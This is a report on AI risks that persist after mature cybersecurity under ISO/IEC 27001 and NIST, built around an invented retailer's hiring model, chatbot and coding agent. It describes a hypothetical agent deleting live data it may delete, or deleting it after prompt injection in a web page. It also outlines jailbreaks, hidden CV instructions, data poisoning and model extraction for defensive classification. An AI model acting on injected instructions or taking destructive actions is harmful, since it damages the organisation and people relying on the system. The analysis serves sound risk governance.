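# AI risks that remain after good cybersecurity, and how to govern them

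## What a mature security programme covers

Information security means protecting information, and the systems that hold it, against theft, tampering and loss. An organisation does this through a security programme, which consists of people, rules and controls. A control is any measure that changes a risk, such as a limit on who may open a file or a log of who opened it. Security programmes predate the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), but much of their content still applies, because an AI model is a file on a server and an AI service runs under accounts and passwords like other software.

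AI can still cause harm when an organisation's security works as designed and nobody attacks it. A hiring model can rank women below equally qualified men. A chatbot can promise a refund that company policy rules out, and a software agent can delete records it had permission to delete. Security programmes do not prevent these harms, partly because of what they protect and partly because of how the people who run them decide which risks to examine.

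The example here is an invented online retailer that is certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and runs three AI systems. A screening model scores job applicants' CVs and passes the best-scoring ones to recruiters. A chatbot answers customers' questions about orders and refunds. A coding agent edits the retailer's software and runs commands on its servers. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts as well as producing text.

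### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 27000*, a 2025 draft of the overview standard that accompanies ISO/IEC 27001, defines information security as the preservation of three properties of information. (ISO (2026) published the finished edition in July 2026.)

Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people or processes. A thief who copies the retailer's store of CVs breaches their confidentiality. Integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness", in the draft's wording, and security staff protect it day to day by preventing unauthorised or accidental changes. If a disgruntled engineer alters the screening model's file so that it favours friends, the model loses its integrity. Availability means that authorised people can access and use information when they need it. If the chatbot goes down in the week before Christmas,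 customers lose that access.

Even if integrity includes "accuracy", the draft gives little support for counting a chatbot's wrong answer as a security failure. The threats it lists include human error, fraud, sabotage, fire and flood, all of which damage information or systems that an organisation already has. When a chatbot misstates the refund policy, the policy on the server remains accurate and complete. The list does show that security has never been only about attackers, since it also covers mistakes such as an administrator carelessly wiping a disk.

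### One turn of an ISO/IEC 27001 management system

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for a management system, which is a repeating cycle of policy, risk assessment, controls, audit and correction. It does not list products to buy or settings to switch on. The current edition is ISO (2022). Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* (2026), a vendor's guide, cites the ISO Survey's figure of 96,709 valid certificates for 2024.

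The cycle starts with management deciding which parts of the organisation the system will cover. Management takes account of dependencies on other organisations and writes this scope down. The scope can be as narrow as management likes, but *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, a specialist's guide from ISO27001security, points out that a certificate covering one department gives no information about security in other departments. The retailer has put the whole company in scope, including all three AI systems, so its later problems will not come from leaving something out.

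Next the company lists what it has to protect and names an owner for each item. Formally, this inventory is one of the standard's reference controls, not a separate step, but a risk assessment is hard to do without it. The retailer's list includes applicants' CVs, customer records, the screening model's files, the instructions and help pages given to the chatbot, the source code, and the coding agent's passwords and keys.

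Then comes the risk assessment, on which most of the later argument turns. The company must fix its criteria in advance, including the level of risk it will accept, and use a method that gives comparable results when someone repeats it. Assessors look for risks "associated with the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability" of the information in scope. They name an owner for each risk, estimate its likelihood and consequences, and compare the result with the criteria. ISO leaves the scale to the organisation. The retailer scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and treats anything above 6. Three lines of its risk register might look like this, with invented figures:

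| Risk | Property | Score before treatment | Treatment | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief uses a recruiter's password to copy CVs | Confidentiality | 4 × 4 = 16 | Second login factor, narrower access | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Insider alters the screening model's file | Integrity | 2 × 5 = 10 | Separate duties, signed files, change log | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Chatbot goes down in peak season | Availability | 3 × 3 = 9 | Spare capacity, rehearsed recovery | 2 × 3 = 6 |

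For each risk above the line, the company chooses a treatment. It can reduce the risk with controls, avoid it by dropping the activity, share it with someone else, or accept it. If it chooses controls, it decides which ones it needs and then compares them with the 93 reference controls in Annex A of the standard: 37 organisational, 8 concerning people, 14 physical and 34 technological. They range from background checks on new staff to the management of user identities. ISO27001security likens the annex to a menu. Companies may choose controls from it, use their own or do both, but they have to read it through to check whether the assessors forgot any they need.

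The company records the outcome of that comparison in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, the reasons for them, whether each is in place, and the reasons for leaving out any control in Annex A. The owners of the risks then approve the treatment plan and formally accept whatever risk is left. Management has wide discretion here. ISO27001security gives the example of a company that accepts the risk of malicious software and installs no conventional antivirus tools. Certification auditors may well challenge the decision, but if the analysis behind it is sound, they cannot withhold the certificate for that reason alone.

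Once the controls are running, the company audits itself at planned intervals. The auditors, who must be impartial, check whether the system meets the standard and the company's own rules, and whether people follow it. Top management reviews the results. When an audit or an incident reveals a failure, the company has to deal with the consequences, find the cause, look for the same fault elsewhere, and later check that the fix worked. The company also repeats its risk assessment on schedule, or sooner if something significant changes. Giving a coding agent access to servers would presumably count as a significant change.

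An outside certification body can audit all this and certify that the management system conforms to the standard. ISO27001security warns readers who depend heavily on another organisation's security not to put too much faith in the certificate.

### The NIST framework, and what "mature" means

Many organisations in the United States describe the same work using the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary catalogue of the results a programme should achieve. Version 2.0 groups these results into six functions (NIST, 2024). Govern covers strategy, policy, roles and oversight. Identify covers understanding assets, suppliers and risks, and Protect covers safeguards such as access control, training and data security. Detect means finding and analysing possible attacks and compromises, Respond means containing an incident, and Recover means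 restoring what it damaged. NIST places Govern at the centre because it shapes how an organisation carries out the other five. All six apply to AI systems as they do to any other technology.

Practitioners use maturity scales to judge how good a programme is, since neither the ISO cycle nor the six functions measure that. NIST's scale has four tiers, which run from Partial, where responses are informal and improvised, through Risk Informed and Repeatable to Adaptive. The *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025), from the US federal cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the five levels that inspectors general use to evaluate federal agencies: ad hoc; defined; consistently implemented; managed and measurable; and optimized. The lower levels concern whether an agency has sound policies at all, and the higher ones concern how routine those policies have become.

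A mature programme, on either scale, is roughly one whose controls the organisation documents, operates, measures and regularly improves. Such a programme can still have faults, and organisations that run one still suffer breaches. In July 2026 the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency rated that agency's programme at level 4, "managed and measurable", with level 4 ratings on 19 of 25 individual metrics, but also identified deficiencies (EPA Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act*, 2026).

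Maturity has a second limit, which matters more for AI. An organisation that moves from level 2 to level 4 does its security work more consistently and has better figures to show it, but that progress does not lead it to look for other kinds of harm. The retailer could reach the top of either scale without anyone in the security team comparing how the screening model scores men and women.

### Residual risk and out-of-scope risk

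People often speak of the risk that "remains after security controls". The phrase runs together two situations that call for different remedies.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after someone has assessed and treated it. In the retailer's register, the theft of CVs scored 16 before treatment and 4 after, so the residual risk is 4. The head of recruitment has accepted it. If the score later looks too high, the company can tighten access further, encrypt more, or stop keeping old CVs.

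An out-of-scope risk never got a score because it threatens none of the three properties that the assessors were looking for. Suppose the screening model, working exactly as its supplier delivered it, gives lower scores to applicants over fifty. Nobody has stolen a CV or changed the model's file, and the service is up, so even a diligent assessor who follows the three properties would have no reason to add this risk to the register. Strengthening the existing controls wouldn't help either, because extra encryption, for example, would leave the retailer's ranking of applicants unchanged. Someone has to assess whether the model treats groups of applicants alike, which requires different evidence and quite possibly a different owner.

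Official definitions make this distinction somewhat less clear. One definition in NIST's *residual risk* glossary entry is the risk that remains after an organisation has documented and carried out its responses, which implies that it knew of the risk. Another is the portion of risk left after security measures. BCMpedia's *Residual Risk* reproduces the definition in ISO Guide 73, the ISO vocabulary of risk management, with a note that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". Under that wording, the unfair ranking might count as residual after all.

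The note makes good sense for risks that assessors could have found but overlooked. For example, if the coding agent deletes a customer database while tidying up, the retailer loses information it needs, which is a loss of availability whether or not the agent had permission. A security assessor could have recorded this risk, and if nobody did, the remedy is a more careful assessment of the same kind. Even that assessment would not find the unfair ranking, so the distinction between such risks and overlooked ones is worth keeping, even where the vocabulary allows people to drop it.

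NIST recognises that some AI risks fall outside cybersecurity. Its Cybersecurity Framework says that people can suffer discrimination or economic loss from the way an organisation processes their data, even without a cybersecurity incident, and that AI carries "many other types of risk" besides those to security and privacy. NIST's draft guidance on securing AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that AI can give confident but incorrect answers, but places considerations beyond cybersecurity outside its scope. BSI's *ISO/IEC 27001 certified?* lists algorithmic bias, unclear decision-making and over-reliance on automation as risks that ISO/IEC 27001 does not cover. BSI sells certification to that standard and to ISO/IEC 42001, the newer management standard for AI, so it gains if readers believe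 they need both, but the text of ISO/IEC 27001 supports its claim.

A company can still extend its security programme to cover other risks. ISO/IEC 27001 obliges it to consider what customers, regulators and other interested parties require, and to decide which of those requirements its security management system will address. The company may also take controls from any source. ISO gives its management standards a common structure partly so that organisations can run several of them as one system. A retailer that wanted its existing risk process to cover unfair rankings could add the criteria and the expertise, and some practitioners would call that a modest extension. But somebody has to decide to add them, and assessing risks to confidentiality, integrity and availability will not prompt that decision.

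### What the retailer has, and what it lacks

The retailer is well protected against threats to its information. Its programme protects applicants' CVs from theft and would probably detect tampering with the screening model's files. The chatbot has spare capacity and a rehearsed recovery plan, and customers cannot use it to see one another's orders. The coding agent works under its own account, with limited rights and a log of its commands, so an outsider who steals its keys can do only limited damage before an alarm goes off. These protections cover much the same components that Megas and colleagues want security teams to secure: models, agents, prompts and data.

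All of those protections can work while the screening model rejects good applicants because of their age, the chatbot invents a refund rule, and the agent makes a destructive change using permissions it properly holds. The retailer needs to find out how much harm of this kind its AI systems can do, how to measure it, who in the company should answer for it, and which of the available remedies reduce it. It also needs to know whether it needs a new system of AI governance, meaning rules, roles and checks for what its AI may do, or whether its existing security programme could be extended to cover most of it.

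## How to tell a security failure from another kind of AI failure

When one of the retailer's AI systems does harm, whether to call the security team depends on how the harm came about. The field's terms don't help much with that decision, because their meanings vary. A research agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), gives two current meanings of "AI security": protecting AI systems from cyber threats, and the effects of advanced AI on national security. Writers usually contrast security with safety, but they use "safety" inconsistently too. Cisco (2025) defines the two separately within one framework, while *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) uses safety to cover both accidental and adversarial harm. Before current AI systems existed, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) described the same ambiguity among people who protect critical infrastructure, and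 argued in *The SEMA referential framework* that removing it makes the coverage of risks more complete.

The retailer can avoid most of this by asking what happened before deciding what to call it.

### Four questions

1. **Was there an adversary?** An adversary is someone trying to make the system do what its operator would reject.
2. **Which protected property did the failure break?** The candidates are confidentiality, integrity and availability, with integrity taken narrowly as freedom from unauthorised change or manipulation. The answer may be none.
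3. **Did anyone act without authorisation?** What matters is what the accounts and permissions allowed. An instruction in a chatbot's prompt does not count as a permission, because the software will carry out a forbidden action anyway if the model ignores the instruction.
4. **Whom did it harm?** It may be the organisation, or applicants, customers and other outsiders.

A failure falls into one of three classes, depending on whether there was an attacker and whether anyone exceeded their permissions. If somebody acted outside their permissions, or a safeguard such as a backup failed, it is an ordinary security failure that happens to involve an AI component. If an attacker succeeded using only the access that any customer or applicant has, it is an AI-specific attack. Controls only partly prevent these attacks, because the system has to accept the kind of input that carries them. If there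 was no attacker and no control failed, it is a failure in normal use.

The other two answers determine who deals with the failure. The security risk assessment could have identified a failure that broke a protected property, but one that broke none, like the screening model's low scores for applicants over fifty, was outside its scope. Who was harmed determines whom the company must inform and who may hold it to account.

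| What happened | Adversary? | Property broken | Unauthorised act? | Harmed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief copies CVs with a recruiter's password | Yes | Confidentiality | Yes | Applicants, retailer | Ordinary security failure |
| Recruiter e-mails the CV file to the wrong firm | No | Confidentiality | Yes, strangers read it | Applicants, retailer | Ordinary security failure |
| Applicant hides text in a CV that tells the model to rank it first | Yes | Integrity | No | Other applicants, retailer | AI-specific attack |
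| Model gives lower scores to applicants over fifty | No | None | No | Applicants | Failure in normal use |

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) made an early version of this distinction in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a joint effort of Microsoft and Harvard. They separated intentional from unintentional failures and assessed whether each of eleven attacks violated the traditional notion of access or authorisation. Seven did not. In one of these, researchers copied a model for judging credit risk by sending it 1,150 ordinary queries in less than ten minutes. The other four did violate access rules, including tampering with a model while a customer downloads it. Some attacks can fall into either group, depending on how they are carried out. Siva Kumar and colleagues put the poisoning of training data among the seven because an ordinary user can do it by feeding a system bad examples.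 If the poisoner instead breaks into the server that holds the training data, it is an ordinary security failure.

### Worst cases and frequencies

The questions about the adversary, the property and the victim follow Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024). *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* compares safety and security by objective, threat model, problem framing, and governance and liability.

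Safety aims to prevent a system from harming the world around it, while security aims to protect the system from malicious outsiders. Qi and colleagues use this distinction to explain a disagreement about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot past its trained refusals. Critics pointed out that the bomb-making advice people obtained this way was naive and impractical, so no harm followed. Security researchers want to protect the refusal mechanism itself, so they count breaking it as a failure even if the advice was useless. The retailer might take the same view of a customer who tricks the chatbot into promising a £5 refund, since the same trick may work for £5,000.

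Threat models also differ, because security work assumes an attacker while much safety work assumes accidents. A filter on the chatbot's answers can reduce accidental harm but still be easy for a determined attacker to bypass, so Qi and colleagues want people to judge it separately against accidents and against attacks.

Their point about problem framing matters most in practice. An attacker who controls what triggers a fault can make it happen every time, even if it would happen by chance only once in a million uses. Suppose one odd phrasing makes the retailer's chatbot grant a £200 refund, and one conversation in a million contains it by chance (these figures are invented). With two million conversations a year, the retailer should expect to lose about £400 annually and might sensibly leave the fault alone. But someone who discovers the phrasing can use it in every conversation, and 500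 of those would cost the retailer £100,000.

Qi and colleagues describe safety work as minimising average loss and security work as a minimax game. In symbols, with θ for the model, x for an input and L for the loss it causes:

- Safety: choose θ to minimise E[L(θ, x)], the average over the inputs of ordinary use.
- Security: choose θ to minimise max L(θ, x), the largest loss over all the inputs an attacker could send.

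A measure that halves accidents is therefore worth having, but a single working attack is often enough to discredit a defence. Preventing accidents and resisting attacks can also conflict, because training a model on hostile inputs tends to improve its worst-case performance but lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the retailer mistook an accidental fault in the screening model for an attack, it could choose a remedy that made the model worse for honest applicants.

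When staff score likelihood in the retailer's risk register, they can base the score for failures in normal use on counts from logs and tests. Past counts are little help in scoring an attack, and a better guide is how easily someone could find the weakness and what they would gain. Error rates in normal use can also shift within weeks, after a supplier's update or a change in who applies for jobs. Qi and colleagues call accidental risks relatively stable once someone has identified them, but they allow for rare surprises and list changing data among safety problems.

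Qi and colleagues point to the governance of medical devices in the United States. Manufacturers already had a risk management framework for safety, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. The retailer has the opposite problem, because its sound security process doesn't cover safety. Liability may also differ between the two kinds of failure, though Qi and colleagues describe US law on this as murky. A company that built no guardrails could be liable for the harm its model causes. If it followed best practice and a user deliberately got round the guardrails, the company might no longer be treated as the cause of the harm. Companies therefore have some reason to describe a failure as an attack, which is a reason to have someone other than the system's owner answer the question about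 the adversary.

### Where intent alone falls short

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent alone. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. They compare the difference to two ways of protecting a message. On a noisy line, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to catch accidental errors. An attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum, so protection against attackers needs a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues also classify misuse by intent. If a patient relies on wrong medical advice that a chatbot gave because of gaps in its training, that is a safety failure, whereas if an attacker manipulates the chatbot into writing malicious code, that is a security failure.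 A medical system can also be secure against data theft but unsafe because of built-in biases.

The definitions are easy to apply, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, has adopted them. But they do not match what security programmes cover. If a recruiter e-mails the CV file to the wrong firm by mistake, a test of intent would make the leak a safety matter, though any security team would treat it as its responsibility. The procedure therefore also includes questions about properties and permissions.

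*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety stops a system from harming its environment, and security stops the environment, including both adversaries and conditions, from harming the system. Threat modelling, in which security staff list what could be done to a system, is therefore a poor way to find what the system may do to others. A safety assessor starts from a hazard. One of Khlaaf's examples is a language model whose text encodes bias that harms some groups more than others, with a severity of "critical" and a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. Safety and security also differ in the evidence they need. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about the Chinese word that covers both, lists hazard coverage and failure rates as typical evidence for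 safety, and blocked attack paths and the handling of vulnerabilities as typical evidence for security.

Singhal (2026), in the most recent contribution, *The Conscience Fallacy*, accepts the usual line between accidents and adversaries but argues that it omits who sets the standard. Security means enforcing a policy that the system's owner wrote, whereas safety means keeping risk across the whole system, including the people in it, to a level that society will tolerate. Singhal is criticising the safety frameworks that leading AI developers write for themselves, but the argument also applies to the retailer. In the third question, "authorised" means authorised by the retailer. Applicants had no say in the retailer's policy, so showing that nobody broke it does not answer an applicant's complaint of unfair treatment.

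The procedure is for sorting failures, and it works badly for sorting rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refunds above $50 need approval. Either an attacker or an honest mistake can cause a breach, and nothing in the rule's wording makes it a safety rule or a security rule. The paper reviews 80 sets of tests for AI agents and declines to sort their requirements into safety and security, because the same requirement often guards against both kinds of failure. The retailer should not sort its controls that way either. A check in the refund software that blocks large payments works whether an attacker or a mistake caused the request, and it needs only one owner.

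### Hard cases

A bored customer provokes the retailer's chatbot to see what it will do, and it replies with an insult. Qi and colleagues place curious users somewhere between accident and attack, and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016. Siva Kumar and colleagues classified Tay as a poisoning attack because the bot learned from what people said to it. The retailer can seldom tell a user's motive from logs, so it needs a test that doesn't depend on motive. Singhal cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety standards, under which designers should anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse". People can be expected to tease a chatbot, so on that view the insult is a failure in normal use, which the retailer should have designed the chatbot to avoid.

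The weakness behind the insult may still matter to security. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that penetration testers, who attack systems with their owners' consent, should look for harmful behaviour as well as stolen access. It counts a model error as a penetration only if there is a feasible path for an adversary, a defined threat model, behaviour that testers can observe, and a violated operational objective. A chatbot that can be teased into rudeness may not meet this test, but one that can be teased into granting refunds does, even if the customer who found out was joking. The retailer can record the joke as a failure in normal use and the weakness it revealed as a vulnerability to AI-specific attack.

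Bad training data is harder to classify, because deliberate tampering and flaws in honest data can produce the same errors. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8%, which changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. A model could also misjudge doses because its honest records included too few patients of some kind. Similarly, if the retailer's screening model marks women down, an insider may have planted false hiring records, or the records may accurately reflect ten years in which managers mostly hired men. Even tests that accurately measure the gap in the model's output may not show which of these caused it.

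The data's history can show which kind of failure occurred: who added which records, whether the training file still matches its signed copy, and whether the records match their sources. If an insider changed the records without permission, this is an ordinary security failure. If an outsider submitted false examples through a feedback form open to everyone, it is an AI-specific attack. If the records are intact and true, the model has failed in normal use, and comparing the file with its signed copy will reveal no problem. After poisoning, the retailer can restore a clean copy of the data and retrain the model. If the data accurately records lopsided hiring, no clean copy exists, so the retailer has to collect other data, change what the model predicts, or stop using it. The women the model rejected suffered the same harm whatever the cause, so the retailer should stop the model first and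 investigate afterwards.

The last case is the coding agent that deletes a customer database using valid credentials. If a thief was using the agent's keys, the deletion is an ordinary security failure. If the agent was following instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page, a technique called prompt injection, it is an AI-specific attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe how prompt injection can lead an agent to misuse an authorised tool while the tool, the account and the infrastructure remain uncompromised. If no attacker was involved and the agent deleted the database because it classified it as clutter, the agent failed in normal use.

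People resist that last answer because a lost database looks like a security incident, and official wording supports both readings. In US law, as NIST reproduces it, information security means protection from "unauthorized" access, use, modification or destruction, but the agent's account was authorised to delete. The same statute describes integrity as guarding against "improper" modification or destruction, which surely includes a mistaken deletion. Hong and colleagues give deleting files as an example of what safety requirements should rule out. The label matters less than the lost availability, which puts the risk in the security register even though no control failed. The security team can also apply the obvious remedy of restricting the account's permissions.

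### Whether "integrity" can cover bias and error

The discussion so far has used integrity in its narrow sense. In a wider sense, a biased ranking or a false answer also lacks integrity, so someone could object that security already covers most of the third class. *The Age of Integrity*, an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, supports the wider sense. It takes integrity to mean that data is correct and accurate from collection to deletion. On that view, a system that cannot guarantee its data's accuracy has suffered an integrity breach "even if no one deliberately manipulated that data". The ISO draft's phrase "accuracy and completeness" leans the same way. The finished edition is unlikely to settle the question, because ISO no longer treats it as a terminology document.

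Most official definitions are narrower. The great majority of those in NIST's *integrity* entry concern improper or unauthorised alteration. One exception, for satellite navigation and similar services, defines integrity as a measure of how far users can trust the information supplied, including the service's ability to warn them when they should not use it. That is quite close to what one would want from a chatbot. ATIS's *integrity* entry, in a telecommunications glossary, defines the word broadly to include logical correctness and reliability, then notes that formal security work uses it more narrowly.

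Some threat taxonomies widen the scope of security without discussing what the word should cover. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) lists nine threat domains, each linked to kinds of business loss. They include bias, unreliable outputs and drift (the loss of accuracy as the world changes) alongside poisoning and theft. Huwyler classified 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025, placing 81 under misuse, 36 under unreliable outputs, 7 under supply chain and 9 across the other six domains, which include bias and drift. Huwyler attributes the low counts for bias and drift to under-reporting, since companies rarely publicise such failures. The figures suggest that a list confined to attacks would miss many incidents, but they don't show how many were adversarial, because "misuse" includes prompt injection, deepfakes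 and employees' use of unapproved AI tools.

If the retailer used the word more broadly, bias and false answers would enter a process that already has risk owners, deadlines, audits and a budget, and nobody would have to persuade management to set up another. The broad sense also covers some faults that the narrow one misses, such as a help page that nobody updated when the refund policy changed.

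It would lose more, I think the evidence suggests, in clarity about what its controls establish.

Signed files and change logs can show that nobody has altered the screening model, even while it marks women down. A report that "integrity controls are effective" would then be true about tampering but badly misleading about fairness. Security staff can check a file against an earlier copy, but no such reference exists for a fair ranking, so someone has to choose which groups to compare and how large a difference to accept.

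Even the broad sense doesn't cover some kinds of bias. Ten years of hiring records can be accurate in every line and still teach a model to prefer men. And if every false answer counted as a breach, the retailer's chatbot would be in breach almost permanently, because every chatbot makes some mistakes. The retailer's incident team would have to set a tolerable error rate, which means using the frequency-based reasoning of safety and calling it security. Huwyler's scheme adds legal and reputational loss to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which suggests that those three properties were too narrow on their own.

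The retailer can get most of the benefit without redefining anything. It can give unfair ranking its own line in the existing register and keep the integrity column for recording whether anyone has tampered with the model.

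## How to compare existing security controls with AI risks

A gap analysis compares the risks an organisation faces with the controls it already has. Security teams often do one before a certification audit by marking which of a standard's controls are in place. The retailer should instead start with its AI systems and what could go wrong with them. A list of security controls has no entry for unfair rankings, so checking it will not reveal that gap.

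Huwyler points out that the EU's AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework all require organisations to assess AI risks but don't prescribe how. The retailer can do this in five steps: list its AI systems, list the risks of each, match each risk to a control, rate how well the control covers the risk, and record the evidence for the rating.

### Finding the systems, including those nobody approved

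The retailer's inventory lists three AI systems, but the company probably uses more. Suppliers add AI features to software it already pays for, and staff sign up for chatbots on their own. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, use the term "shadow AI" for staff use of AI tools without the organisation's knowledge. They report that when the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to type sensitive official data into generative AI tools, civil servants were already widely using the tools to draft policy and letters. They also cite a 2025 survey by the security vendor UpGuard, in which over 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with an AI platform. UpGuard has an interest in alarming figures, but even a much lower rate would leave most companies with tools missing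 from their inventories.

Unapproved software is an old problem, but Salahuddin and colleagues say AI tools differ because they send sensitive data to outside platforms for processing. Consumer chatbots run in a browser, so they don't appear on an ordinary asset register. The security team can look for them in web traffic logs, expense claims and the list of outside services that staff have joined with a work account. It should also ask each department directly, and promise not to punish honest answers, because a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no trace in company logs.

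Suppose the retailer does this and learns that two recruiters paste CVs into a free chatbot for summaries. The chatbot becomes the fourth system on the list. For each system, the team records who owns it, who supplies it, what it decides or does, which accounts it uses, and whom its mistakes would affect.

### Matching risks to controls, and rating the match

The assessors next list what could go wrong with each system. They can use the questions about adversaries, properties, permissions and victims, along with Appendix B of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in January 2023 as a voluntary guide to managing AI risks of all kinds. The appendix lists how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. For example, training data may not represent the people the system will judge, and it can become outdated. Intentional or unintentional changes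 during training can fundamentally alter performance. Testers may also struggle to decide what to test, because AI systems don't go through the same controls as conventional code.

For each risk, the assessors then name the existing control that would make the harm less likely or less severe. If there is none, they record a gap rather than the control that sounds closest. For example, change control on the chatbot's help pages keeps the pages correct, but it does not stop the chatbot from making false statements about refunds. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for auditors, has a good rule for such cases: "named gaps over weak matches". In a check against the twelve risk areas in NIST's guidance on generative AI, it reports direct coverage of seven, partial coverage of four, and a gap for intellectual property. Its entry for leaks of confidential information could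 have been counted as a match for intellectual property, but that entry would not have helped anyone with a copyright dispute.

Salahuddin and colleagues use three ratings, which the retailer can adapt. Their "full" means that a framework contains explicit controls or accountability structures for a problem, "partial" means general guidance that needs substantial adaptation, and "none" means no relevant provision. Those definitions suit documents. For controls in operation, the retailer should require more:

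- **Full:** a control addresses this risk, and a record shows that it works against it.
- **Partial:** a control reduces the risk, but the assessors can name a part that it leaves.
- **None:** no control changes the likelihood or the consequences.

The last step is to record the evidence for each rating, so that assessors don't overrate a control. A policy shows only that a rule exists, and a log can show that people follow it. The retailer usually needs a test or a count of failures to show that the rule reduces the harm. If the assessors can't produce either, they should not enter "full".

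The retailer's table might begin like this, with invented evidence:

| System | Risk | Closest existing control | Coverage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening model | Thief copies CVs | Second login factor, narrow access | Full | Access review; failed break-in test |
| Screening model | Hidden text in a CV raises its rank | Malware scan of uploads | Partial | Scan stops infected files; nobody has tried hidden text |
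| Screening model | Lower scores for applicants over fifty | No control | None | Nobody has compared scores by age |
| Screening model | Rankings worsen as the jobs change | No control | None | Last accuracy check was before purchase |
| Chatbot | Outage in peak season | Spare capacity, rehearsed recovery | Full | Report of the last rehearsal |
| Chatbot | Promises a refund that policy rules out | No control | None | Help pages are correct; nobody samples the answers |
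| Coding agent | Deletes live data it may delete | Nightly backup | Partial | Restore test worked, but lost a day's orders |
| Free chatbot | CVs leave the company | Acceptable-use rule, web filter | Partial | Filter blocks some AI sites, not this one |
| Free chatbot | Summary omits a qualification | No control | None | No record of which CVs went through it |

Two of the nine rows have full coverage. The retailer should not turn this into a score of 22%, because the figure would change if someone split one risk into three or thought of another. Reading the table row by row is more useful. The rows rated "partial" show which controls the security team could extend. The rows rated "none" mostly need measurements that nobody in the company has made yet, and perhaps owners outside security. The same system can have full coverage for one risk and none for another, as the screening model does,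 so whether it is covered depends on the risk.

The retailer should repeat the exercise when it buys a system, when a supplier changes a model, or when staff start using an old tool for a new purpose. Someone from recruitment and someone from customer service should take part, since they know what a bad ranking or a bad answer looks like and the security team may not.

### The new security guidance for AI

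ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, argued in an earlier report that because AI is in essence software, general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 can reduce some AI risks if there is guidance on how to apply them. It added that this approach has limits. Standards bodies have since begun writing that guidance, so a security team comparing its controls with AI risks in 2026 has help that it lacked in 2023.

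The Cyber AI Profile, a December 2025 draft by Megas and colleagues, adds AI considerations to the outcomes listed in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It assumes that the reader already has a security programme, so it suits the retailer, but it is unfinished. Public comment closed on 30 January 2026, and the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, describes three working sessions in April and May and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists what participants raised in January, including governance, the need for consistent terms, and how to keep the profile stable over time.

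The page's new title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Earlier documents keep their original wording.

NIST's second project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS, called COSIS since October), is more detailed. It draws on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Each overlay adapts a selection of those controls to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* presents the catalogue as a way to manage AI risks with methods similar to those used for any software. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

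NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive overlay for the January workshop. Its example resembles the retailer's situation. A company uses a model to scan CVs, predict which candidates will succeed and automate the first round of screening, then updates the model based on later interviews and hires. NIST takes a catalogue of attacks on AI, maps each attack to controls, sets aside the controls an organisation should already have, and adapts the rest.

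The outline discusses eleven controls as examples. Five, including vulnerability scanning and least privilege (limiting each account to the access it needs), are already in the baseline that NIST assumes such an organisation has implemented. The retailer would mostly have to widen their scope, for instance by giving the model's training process its own account. The retailer would add the other six, such as boundary protections that stop attackers from extracting information about the model. Each control refers to at least one attack in the catalogue.

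Bias and drift appear in the outline only under impact analysis, the control that has staff study a change before they make it. NIST warns that a minor configuration change could introduce bias or drift or affect accuracy, and it widens the analysis to cover the model's behaviour. This could help the retailer when its supplier ships an update, but not if the model had scored older applicants lower since it arrived, because there would be no change to analyse. Another control, on quality metrics, bars deployment of a model that misses the organisation's targets, but the outline describes those metrics as benchmarks for resilience against known attacks. The retailer could add a fairness target.

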